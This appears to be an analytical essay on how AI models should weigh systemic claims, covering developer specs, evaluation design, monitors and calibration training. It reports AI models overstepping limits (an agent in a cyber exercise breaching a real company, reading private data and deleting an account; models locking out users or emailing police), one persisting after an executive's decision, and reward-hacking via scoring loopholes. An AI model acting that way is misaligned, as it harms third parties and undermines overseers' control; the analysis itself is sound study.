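Suppose a user writes that five inspectors have left a regulator this year, and that all five had criticised large companies and all signed non-disclosure agreements. The user then asks why the regulator is purging its critics.

A dismissive assistant might answer: "There is no evidence of a purge. Staff turnover is normal, and claims like this can damage trust in public institutions." The first sentence is wrong because the departures are evidence, however weak. The second ignores the user's evidence, and the assistant could have said the same thing if the user had attached a leaked list of inspectors to get rid of.

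A credulous assistant might answer, "You've noticed something disturbing. Five critics silenced in a single year points to a coordinated effort to protect powerful companies." This answer replaces "signed" with "silenced" and adds a motive the user never mentioned.

A better answer would be something like this:

> Five departures in a year is a lot for a group this small, and it's fair to ask why all five were critics. But nothing you've sent shows that they left because of their reports, so that link is an inference. The non-disclosure agreements aren't much evidence if everyone who leaves has to sign one. A purge could explain the departures, but the regulator may also have closed an office where all five worked, or individual managers may have made life difficult for critics without orders from above. On what you've told me, I'd put a deliberate purge at only 1% or 2%, because purges are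 rare and one reorganisation could account for all five departures. If you can rule out a shared cause like that, I'd go as high as 70%. I'd ask for the regulator's staff records for the past two years, with each inspector's office, leaving date and reason for leaving. They'd show whether an office closed and whether other critics stayed. If critics left several offices while their colleagues stayed, I'd take a purge much more seriously.

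The percentages follow from the figures used earlier for the regulator, including a 1% chance of some event that would make all five leave. Someone who knows the regulator should adjust those figures. Even a 1% probability is enough to justify the next step, looking up office closures. If the search takes half an hour, and missing a real purge would set the journalist back eight working days of eight hours each, the search is worth doing at any probability above about 0.8%.

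### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it to train them. It rules out lies, and also false impressions created through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Claude should express as much confidence as it has and no more. On contested questions, the constitution calls for balance where informed people disagree over values or ambiguous evidence, and for a plain answer where the evidence is clear. It also describes being too cautious as just as real a risk as being harmful, so it treats both credulous synthesis and reflexive dismissal as faults, though it doesn't use those terms.

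The constitution also asks Claude to distrust some of its own conclusions. Claude should not undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning. During long tasks, it should be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a boundary doesn't apply.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as requiring a model to give a true account of its knowledge and actions, and to admit where it is unsure. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention that an August revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "why is the regulator purging its critics?" In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that allows the model to raise overlooked consequences and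 help users reflect, but not to treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

Neither developer says how probable a systemic claim must be before a model may assert it. Most such claims fall between the constitution's two cases, because the evidence is neither clear nor evenly balanced. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new ones have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, which is reasonable for a research question. They accept that rules make more sense where errors are severe, and by that standard a rule seems well suited to accusations against named people.

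These documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

### Why acting needs more than asserting

Someone who reads a wrong answer can check it before acting on it, but an agent that acts on the same mistake may affect other people before anyone checks it.

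An early example was harmless because it took place in a simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When it noticed that it was still paying the routine fee of $2 a day, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. The charges were real within the simulation, and charging a closed business would be suspicious. But the simulation offered no way to close the business, so it was still open, and the model had treated its own earlier conclusion as a record that it was closed.

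The next case is the cybersecurity exercise that Hu and colleagues cite as an example of an unsupported link. Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of a user. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration gave the model internet access, although its instructions said it had none. After about 1,800 actions without success, the model found a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account. In four separate runs, the model mistook the same company for the target.

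The false instruction gave the inference some support, since a site that an isolated machine can reach is probably part of the exercise. But when Anthropic later questioned the model at various points in the attack, its answers showed more awareness than this excuse suggests. It answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it had none.

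A model might give way to any pointed question, so that concession alone doesn't show much. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers replayed the moment of discovery with extra evidence in front of the model:

| What the researchers added | How often the model engaged with the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
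| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost always only to read |
| A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model already believed it was. The model lacked a reason to think it had permission, and it considered ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of the replays.

Even the model's own estimates didn't justify the attack. When asked what the system was, it gave, on average, a 25% chance that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. Under the threshold rule, attacking at those odds makes sense only if breaking into a stranger's systems is less than about three times as bad as leaving a practice exercise unfinished.

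Under OpenAI's new rules, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation. This is a good rule for a model that might otherwise convince itself that nothing is at stake. It would not have stopped Opus 4.7, which had correctly identified the company as real. An agent also needs to be able to name the person who gave it permission, and to stop if it has only inferred that permission exists.

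Having a task to finish can also change how a model interprets evidence. In another of the incidents, an unreleased Claude model assessed whether the internet it had reached was real. It described 31% of its observations as signs of a real system. Anthropic then showed the same observations one at a time to a fresh copy of the model with no task to finish, which classed 66% of them that way. Since both copies had the same observations, the difference came from the task or from the conclusions the first copy had already reached.

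Anthropic made a similar mistake about the models. Its July account attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that everything they reached was part of the exercise. The later assessment says the company should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

### Should an assistant report wrongdoing?

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which users were committing serious wrongdoing and the model had tools and instructions to take initiative. The model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

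The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a more recent test in which Claude noticed that a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test before its launch. A simulated version of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude kept raising it, then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on how to blow the whistle. Helping her was milder than emailing the police, because she still decided whether to report. But the rejection was weak evidence of a cover-up, because an executive would reject a mistaken concern as well as a true one he wanted to hide.

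The case for letting assistants report wrongdoing is that they will see a great deal of it. They read contracts, accounts and trial data that few employees read in full, and they don't risk losing a job or a pension. If an assistant notices that a company has falsified a drug trial and tells only the manager who falsified it, patients may die. A tip to a regulator could also prompt an investigation without deciding whether anyone is guilty, just as the Globe's editors ordered an investigation on much less evidence than they needed for publication.

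The main argument against letting assistants report suspected crimes is the number of false reports. Suppose assistants read the records of a million companies, of which 1 in 1,000 is committing fraud. If they recognise 90% of the frauds and wrongly suspect 1% of the honest companies, they will report 900 frauds and 9,990 honest companies, so only about 1 report in 12 will be right. Investigators would soon stop reading them. An assistant also usually sees only the documents that someone gave it and can't telephone a witness. A rival who knew that it reported crimes could give it a misleading selection of true documents, much as Hu and colleagues led models to accept rumours by showing them feeds of true posts. Users might also stop showing assistants anything sensitive.

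Another objection is about who should decide. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. A model that reports its user to the police because society would be better off is pursuing that goal on its own.

The argument about false reports depends largely on who receives them. If a company's own compliance officer needs an hour to check a suspicion, and missing a real fraud would do as much harm as wasting 100 hours, a suspicion is worth reporting to the officer when it has more than about a 1% chance of being right. Suspicions that are right 1 time in 12 easily meet that standard. They wouldn't justify a report to the police, which can seriously damage an honest company before anyone clears it. So a company could reasonably designate someone to receive its assistant's suspicions, and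 the assistant could send that person the documents with the inferred links marked. This wouldn't help when the people in charge are committing the fraud.

Askell and colleagues take a similar position. Claude may raise concerns, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel set up by someone with the authority to do so. They think reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be justified in principle, once other options have failed. For now they want Claude to rule it out almost entirely, because its judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. They acknowledge that a conscientious human professional might sometimes do otherwise.

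## How to test and train for this judgement

Someone has to measure a model's judgement before anyone can trust it to report wrongdoing, or even to judge a systemic claim. Many experiments so far could not measure this, because a model that rejected every systemic claim would have got a perfect score. A better test has to also include systemic claims that the facts support.

### Matched sets of facts

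Take the five critical inspectors who left the regulator. A tester could write three sets of documents about them, similar in length and tone, in which every statement is true within the test:

| Version | What the documents add | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | An email in which the director lists the five names and a date by which they must be gone | A purge is very likely |
| Unsupported | Routine details, such as job titles and leaving dates | A purge is possible but improbable |
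| Refuted | Minutes showing that the regulator decided to close the inspectors' office before they wrote their reports, and that everyone in it left | A purge is very unlikely |

A dismissive assistant will fail the first version, and a credulous one will fail the other two. All three make the same accusation about the same topic, so the assistant can't pass by reacting to how the claim sounds. The tester should ask the assistant both whether the documents establish a purge and how probable one is, because an unsupported claim may still be true.

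The stories about the promotion and the bed and breakfast in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* come in three such versions, but two stories are too few to measure a model's judgement. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* shows how to vary the difficulty. The share of event pairs in the wrong order ranges from 80% to 90% in some of its misleading summaries to only 5% to 15% in others. It also includes reworded copies of the correct and misleading summaries, so that a checker can't succeed just by penalising an unusual way of telling a story. A test of systemic claims could similarly use evidence ranging from the director's email to a vague hint.

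The tester could then swap the names and the political direction. If a left-wing minister appointed the director in one copy and a right-wing minister did in another, the assistant should give the claim the same probability in both, unless the two parties have different records of purging staff. If the probabilities differ without that reason, the assistant is judging the claim partly by who is accused.

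Names also matter because a model may remember the real case. When Hu and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini only the rumours, it recognised the event behind 44.5% of them. After they replaced the names with fictional ones, it recognised 5.5%. In their controls, replacing only the names in finished posts barely affected three small models' verdicts, but generating new posts about the renamed events lowered the share of "true" verdicts by 20 to 25 percentage points, because the stories in the new posts were different. A tester measuring the effect of names should therefore change only the names.

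### Old cases and invented worlds

Real cases make a more realistic test if the model sees only the evidence available before the answer came out. Testers could give it what reporters had on Watergate by 1 July 1972, the hospital's table of incidents on Lucia de Berk's shifts, or the October 2002 intelligence on Iraq. However, every large model's training data includes how these cases ended. Events after the training cutoff avoid this problem, but the answers may take years to arrive.

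Famous cases are also a filtered sample, since people remember accusations that turned out to be spectacularly right or wrong. A better sample would follow a fixed rule, such as every allegation of corporate fraud that a particular newspaper printed in one year. The tester also needs many cases, because a single outcome can't show whether a 30% estimate was reasonable. About 30 of every 100 claims that a model rates at 30% should be true.

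Testers can use invented worlds, where they know every answer and no model could have memorised it. Hu and colleagues generated 134 such worlds, in which known relations, such as order in time or location, connect the entities. If one fact puts event A before event B and another puts B before C, a program can confirm that the two facts establish that A came before C. Three small models accepted between 96% and 100% of the claims that the facts established, including those that required several steps of inference. A model that accepts every claim would do just as well, so this result is useful only alongside the acceptance rate for unsupported claims.

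Neither Hu and colleagues nor Mai and colleagues swapped political direction or cut real cases off at a date, so those two parts of the test are only proposals.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

A tester should score sensitivity (d′), criterion and calibration separately. Like sensitivity, the criterion has a formula:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A judge who leans neither way scores 0, a strict judge scores above 0, and a lenient judge scores below 0. The simplest check of calibration compares a judge's average stated confidence with the share of verdicts that are right.

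Here are four imaginary assistants that judge 80 true claims and 158 false ones:

| Assistant | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c | Average confidence | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | None | – | 66% | 66% |
| Strict | 31% | 7% | 1 | 1 | 72% | 72% |
| Lenient | 93% | 69% | 1 | −1 | 90% | 52% |
| More sensitive, slightly lenient | 89% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 80% | 70% |

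The strict assistant has the highest accuracy, although the last one is better at telling true claims from false. The strict and lenient assistants are equally good at this, but their accuracy differs by 20 points because two-thirds of the claims are false, which favors strictness. With equal numbers of true and false claims, both would score 62%, the last assistant would score 75%, and rejecting every claim would score 50%.

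Calibration is no better as the only measure. The assistant that rejects every claim with 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 66% of the claims are false, but its answers are useless for deciding which claims to believe.

### A monitor that looks for direct support

The mix of 80 true claims and 158 false or unverified ones comes from a real experiment. Hu and colleagues built a monitor to protect models from misleading feeds of true posts. It works in four steps:

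1. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads each post and decides whether it establishes the claim, merely suggests it, counts against it or is irrelevant.
2. The monitor measures how strongly the feed promotes the claim. It adds the posts that establish or suggest the claim, subtracts those that count against it, and divides by half the number of posts, rounded up. It cuts off any result below 0 or above 1.
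3. It raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.5 and no single post establishes the claim.
4. After an alarm, the model that has to judge the claim sees a warning that the posts only suggest it. It can now answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false".

Suppose a feed has seven posts, of which five suggest the claim, one counts against it and one is irrelevant. The score is (5 − 1)/4 = 1, so the monitor raises an alarm. One post that established the claim would have prevented the alarm.

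The monitor raised an alarm for 91.1% of feeds composed to promote a rumour and for only 4.4% of feeds of ordinary reports in chronological order. When Hu and colleagues composed feeds for the true claims in the same way, those feeds promoted their claims about as strongly as the rumour feeds did. But the monitor found direct support in 38.8% of the feeds for true claims, compared with 6.3% of those for rumours.

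With the warning and the new option, the accuracy of four small models rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on the original items and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on the anonymised ones. Accuracy on the anonymised items reached 68.3% to 76.8%, but rejecting all 238 claims would have scored 66.4%. Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of error remain. A model could score 76.8% by rejecting every rumour along with 69% of the true claims.

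Using the monitor's labels alone would have worked almost as well as using the models. A rule that accepts a claim only if a post is labelled as establishing it would have been right on about 75% of the anonymised items. Most of the models' improvement may therefore have come from following the warning, which told them to answer "uncertain" if the posts only suggested the claim. Having "uncertain" as an option could also have prevented some of the false acceptances, and the experiment did not separate this effect from the warning's.

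If a claim is true but the posts don't establish it, "uncertain" may be the best answer, yet the scoring counts it as an error. Matched sets avoid this problem because the tester decides in advance what each set of facts supports.

### Conclusions that no single post establishes

The monitor's main weakness is that it looks for support one post at a time. Hu and colleagues give the example of a plane that descended rapidly. Two altitude readings from the same aircraft, with the time between them, are enough to show this, but neither reading is enough alone. The monitor would label each reading as merely suggestive and might flag a conclusion that follows from the two together.

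Nearly all systemic claims are of this kind, including the one about Boston's priests, so the monitor would probably have warned the Globe against its correct conclusion. The experiment can hardly measure this problem, because only eight of its 80 true claims required interpreting several facts. The monitor found direct support for two of those eight, compared with 29 of the 72 claims about a single fact.

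Hu and colleagues propose a version that would list the premises a conclusion needs, connect each premise to its source and check every step between them. They also suggest scoring the support labels separately from the final verdicts on both supported and unsupported stories, to distinguish better checking from a general reluctance to accept them. They have tested neither idea. The first would suit systemic claims much better, but many such claims are only probable given their premises, so the checker would have to weigh evidence as well as verify logic.

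### Games that made people more suspicious

Psychologists have faced this problem with people. In the browser game Bad News, players learn tricks such as impersonation and emotional language by spreading misinformation themselves. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards, but that could mean they had become more discerning or just more suspicious.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, to find out whether players got better at telling true news from false or just became more suspicious of all news. They used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. If people rate headlines from 1 to 7, a researcher can treat each rating in turn as the lowest that counts as "true", and plot the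 share of true headlines rated "true" (the hit rate) against the share of false ones rated "true" (the false-alarm rate). The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. It is 50% for someone who guesses, and it doesn't change if people become more suspicious of every headline but still rate them in the same order.

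When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made people more inclined to call all news false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports new data with the same pattern.

Other researchers had reported better discernment. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, players improved mainly because they trusted false items less, while their ratings of real news fell for some sets of headlines and rose for another. But Higham and his co-authors warn that the usual measure, the gap between average ratings of true and false news, can grow without any gain in discernment. Suppose everyone becomes a little more suspicious, and the average rating of false headlines falls from 4 to 3. If the true headlines are so famous that people still rate them 7, the gap grows from 3 points to 4. Something similar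 probably affected the first evaluation of Bad News, in which players rated the true headlines close to the top of the scale before they played.

A study of 1,002 people in India seemed to be a stronger exception, because discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, so the second set may simply have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor suspicion changed significantly.

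The games' defenders have since replied with a much larger analysis. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* reports that the analysis also found no added bias towards calling news false. Stafford thinks this makes it more likely that the training works, but notes that all the experiments come from the proponents' own research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, combining all 33 adds little to the evidence from one.

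Both sides could be partly right. Seabrooke and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so their study could easily miss an improvement of 0.1. Feedback may also help people more than the game does. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise an experiment with 2,558 people in which players who also did exercises with feedback improved by a tiny 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played did not improve.

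A developer who trains a model on examples of misinformation could repeat the mistake of the early studies by counting only the false claims the model now rejects.

### Reminders and internal steering

Mai and colleagues tried two remedies on small open models. One was a reminder to outline alternative explanations, weigh the evidence for and against a connection, avoid overconfidence and acknowledge uncertainty. The other, internal steering, changed the model's calculations directly.

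For the steering, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features with and without the reminder and picked the ten that changed most. The reminder had strengthened features related to analysis and weakened those that tracked details of the story. They then added a small amount of the same change to the model's activity as it wrote its answer without the reminder.

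Both remedies lowered the ratings of the ambiguous stories, on the scale where 4 means "uncertain" and 7 means "a great deal":

| Model | No remedy | Reminder | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 5.94 | 4.90 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 4.14 | 3.44 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.12 | 3.80 | 4.04 |

Steering lowered answer quality by about 5%. When Mai and colleagues made the steering five times stronger, the Llama model's rating fell to 4.06, but 32 of its 100 answers were invalid. The choice of features mattered, though perhaps less than the researchers hoped. Steering with ten random features lowered the same model's rating to 5.31, more than two-fifths of the drop caused by the chosen ten. A random change of the same overall size had almost no effect.

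We can't tell from these results whether the models became more discerning, because Mai and colleagues did not try the remedies on the versions of the stories with clear evidence for or against a connection. If the reminder lowered ratings for clear evidence of a connection as much as for ambiguous evidence, the models would have become more dismissive. DeepSeek's results give reason for concern, because its ratings were already close to "uncertain" and both remedies lowered them further, even though the stories contain some weak evidence of a connection.

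The reminder for the two tasks about groups has another fault. It instructed the models to compare only the proportions of good reports and to treat the total number as irrelevant. This made them choose the smaller community more often. DeepSeek, for example, chose it 50% of the time instead of 28%. But a longer record is better evidence than a shorter one with the same proportion, so the reminder replaced one error with a milder one.

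### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can reward a model for stating accurate probabilities instead of telling it to be careful. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns points, and the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's confidence doesn't affect this reward, so it isn't penalised for guessing and sounding certain. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that such training can be expected to make a model overconfident.

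A proper scoring rule is one under which a judge does best, on average, by stating the probability they really believe. The best-known is the Brier score:

Brier score = (q − a)²

Here q is the stated probability, and a is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose the journalist's evidence makes a purge 70% likely. She can work out the average score for anything she might say:

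| Stated probability of a purge | Score if there was a purge | Score if there wasn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

This is true for any probability. If the real chance is p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on what she says, and it is smallest when q equals p. The second term is the uncertainty left by her evidence, which she can reduce only by finding better evidence. A dismissive judge who says 5% and a credulous one who says 100% both do worse than one who honestly reports p.

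In 2025, Damani and colleagues at MIT combined this rule with the usual reward, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains. The model gives an answer and states its confidence in it. It gets 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score for its confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 points on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40. If the chance is p, stating confidence p earns p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

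*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out a loophole in a reward that uses the logarithmic score, which is also proper but has no limit on its penalties. A model with a 50% chance of being right would gain 0.5 points for correctness on average but lose 0.69 for reporting its confidence honestly. It could score better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence, which incurs almost no penalty. Under the Brier version, the honest answer scores 0.25 on average and the deliberately wrong one scores 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models do exploit such loopholes on practical datasets.

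More recent work varies the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *SanSi* (2026) trains a model that chooses among listed options. It subtracts the probability the model gave an option from the reward for choosing that option, which on average has the same effect as the Brier score. In three training runs, calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right) was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training. *SanSi* therefore improved calibration somewhat but not accuracy, which was about 72% either way.

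### Which claims have answers to train on

All of these methods require a known right answer, and many systemic claims don't have an agreed one. The easiest way to get known answers is to invent the worlds. A program could generate 10,000 imaginary regulators, give some a purge and others an office closure, and produce the documents that each would leave behind. The developer would know whether a purge had happened at each regulator and could often calculate how probable a purge was given the documents. *Narrow Decision Models* notes that when the answer is known, training can apply the scoring rule directly to the model's probabilities without reinforcement learning. But the model may learn patterns specific to the program, for example that closures always appear in the minutes, and do no better with a real regulator.

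Settled cases from courts, audits and declassified files are more realistic, but their labels are imperfect. A plot that nobody ever exposed will appear in the records as a false accusation, so a model trained on these records may underestimate the likelihood of well-hidden plots. A developer could also ask the model to forecast the chance that an auditor will confirm a suspected fraud by next December, then score the forecast at that point. The model can't have memorised the outcome, but this trains it to predict what auditors will announce, which may differ from what happened.

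For disputes without a settled answer, such as the origin of COVID-19, training a model to repeat an official position would teach it to defer to whichever body the developer picked. A developer could still reward consistency, for instance by checking that the probabilities the model gives to rival explanations add up to 100% and stay the same when the names are swapped. These checks would reveal some errors, since inconsistent answers can't all be right, but a model could pass them and still be wrong.

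Whether calibration learned on questions with clear answers would carry over to claims about institutions is also unknown.

### How rewards can teach either error

Developers also train models on what people approve of, which can reward replies that accept a larger claim on weak evidence. Suppose a user's theory has a 20% chance of being true. If users approve of 80% of replies that agree with them and 50% of replies that say "about 20%", training will favour agreement however weak the evidence is. The Brier score, where lower is better, would favour the honest reply, which would average 0.16, compared with 0.72 for a reply that says 95%.

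Penalties for error can also have the opposite effect and make a model reject claims that are probably true. Suppose a developer deducts nine points when a model endorses a false theory and one point when it rejects a true one. By the threshold rule for assertions, a model that can only endorse or reject should then reject any claim that is less than 90% likely to be true, even one that is 80% likely. If the developer doesn't penalise rejections of true claims, the model can avoid every penalty by rejecting everything. Developers may end up with lopsided penalties like these because a chatbot that endorses an absurd theory is more embarrassing than one that dismisses a real scandal, and a dismissal is harder to notice. This might help explain why models with safety training often reject valid causal links, though nobody has shown that it does.

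The two calculations are arguments about incentives, not experimental results. They suggest training a model's probabilities with a proper scoring rule and applying any stricter threshold for accusations afterwards. The model could then say that a purge is 80% likely and still decline to write an article accusing the director.

Even a proper scoring rule can teach a model to dismiss claims if nearly all the claims in training are false. When only 1 in 100 is true, a model that answers 1% every time gets an average Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent. A balanced set may instead teach the model that half of all suspected purges are real. To avoid both problems, each exercise could state the base rate, for example that 2 in 100 regulators in this invented country purge their staff in a given year, and the rate could vary from one country to the next.
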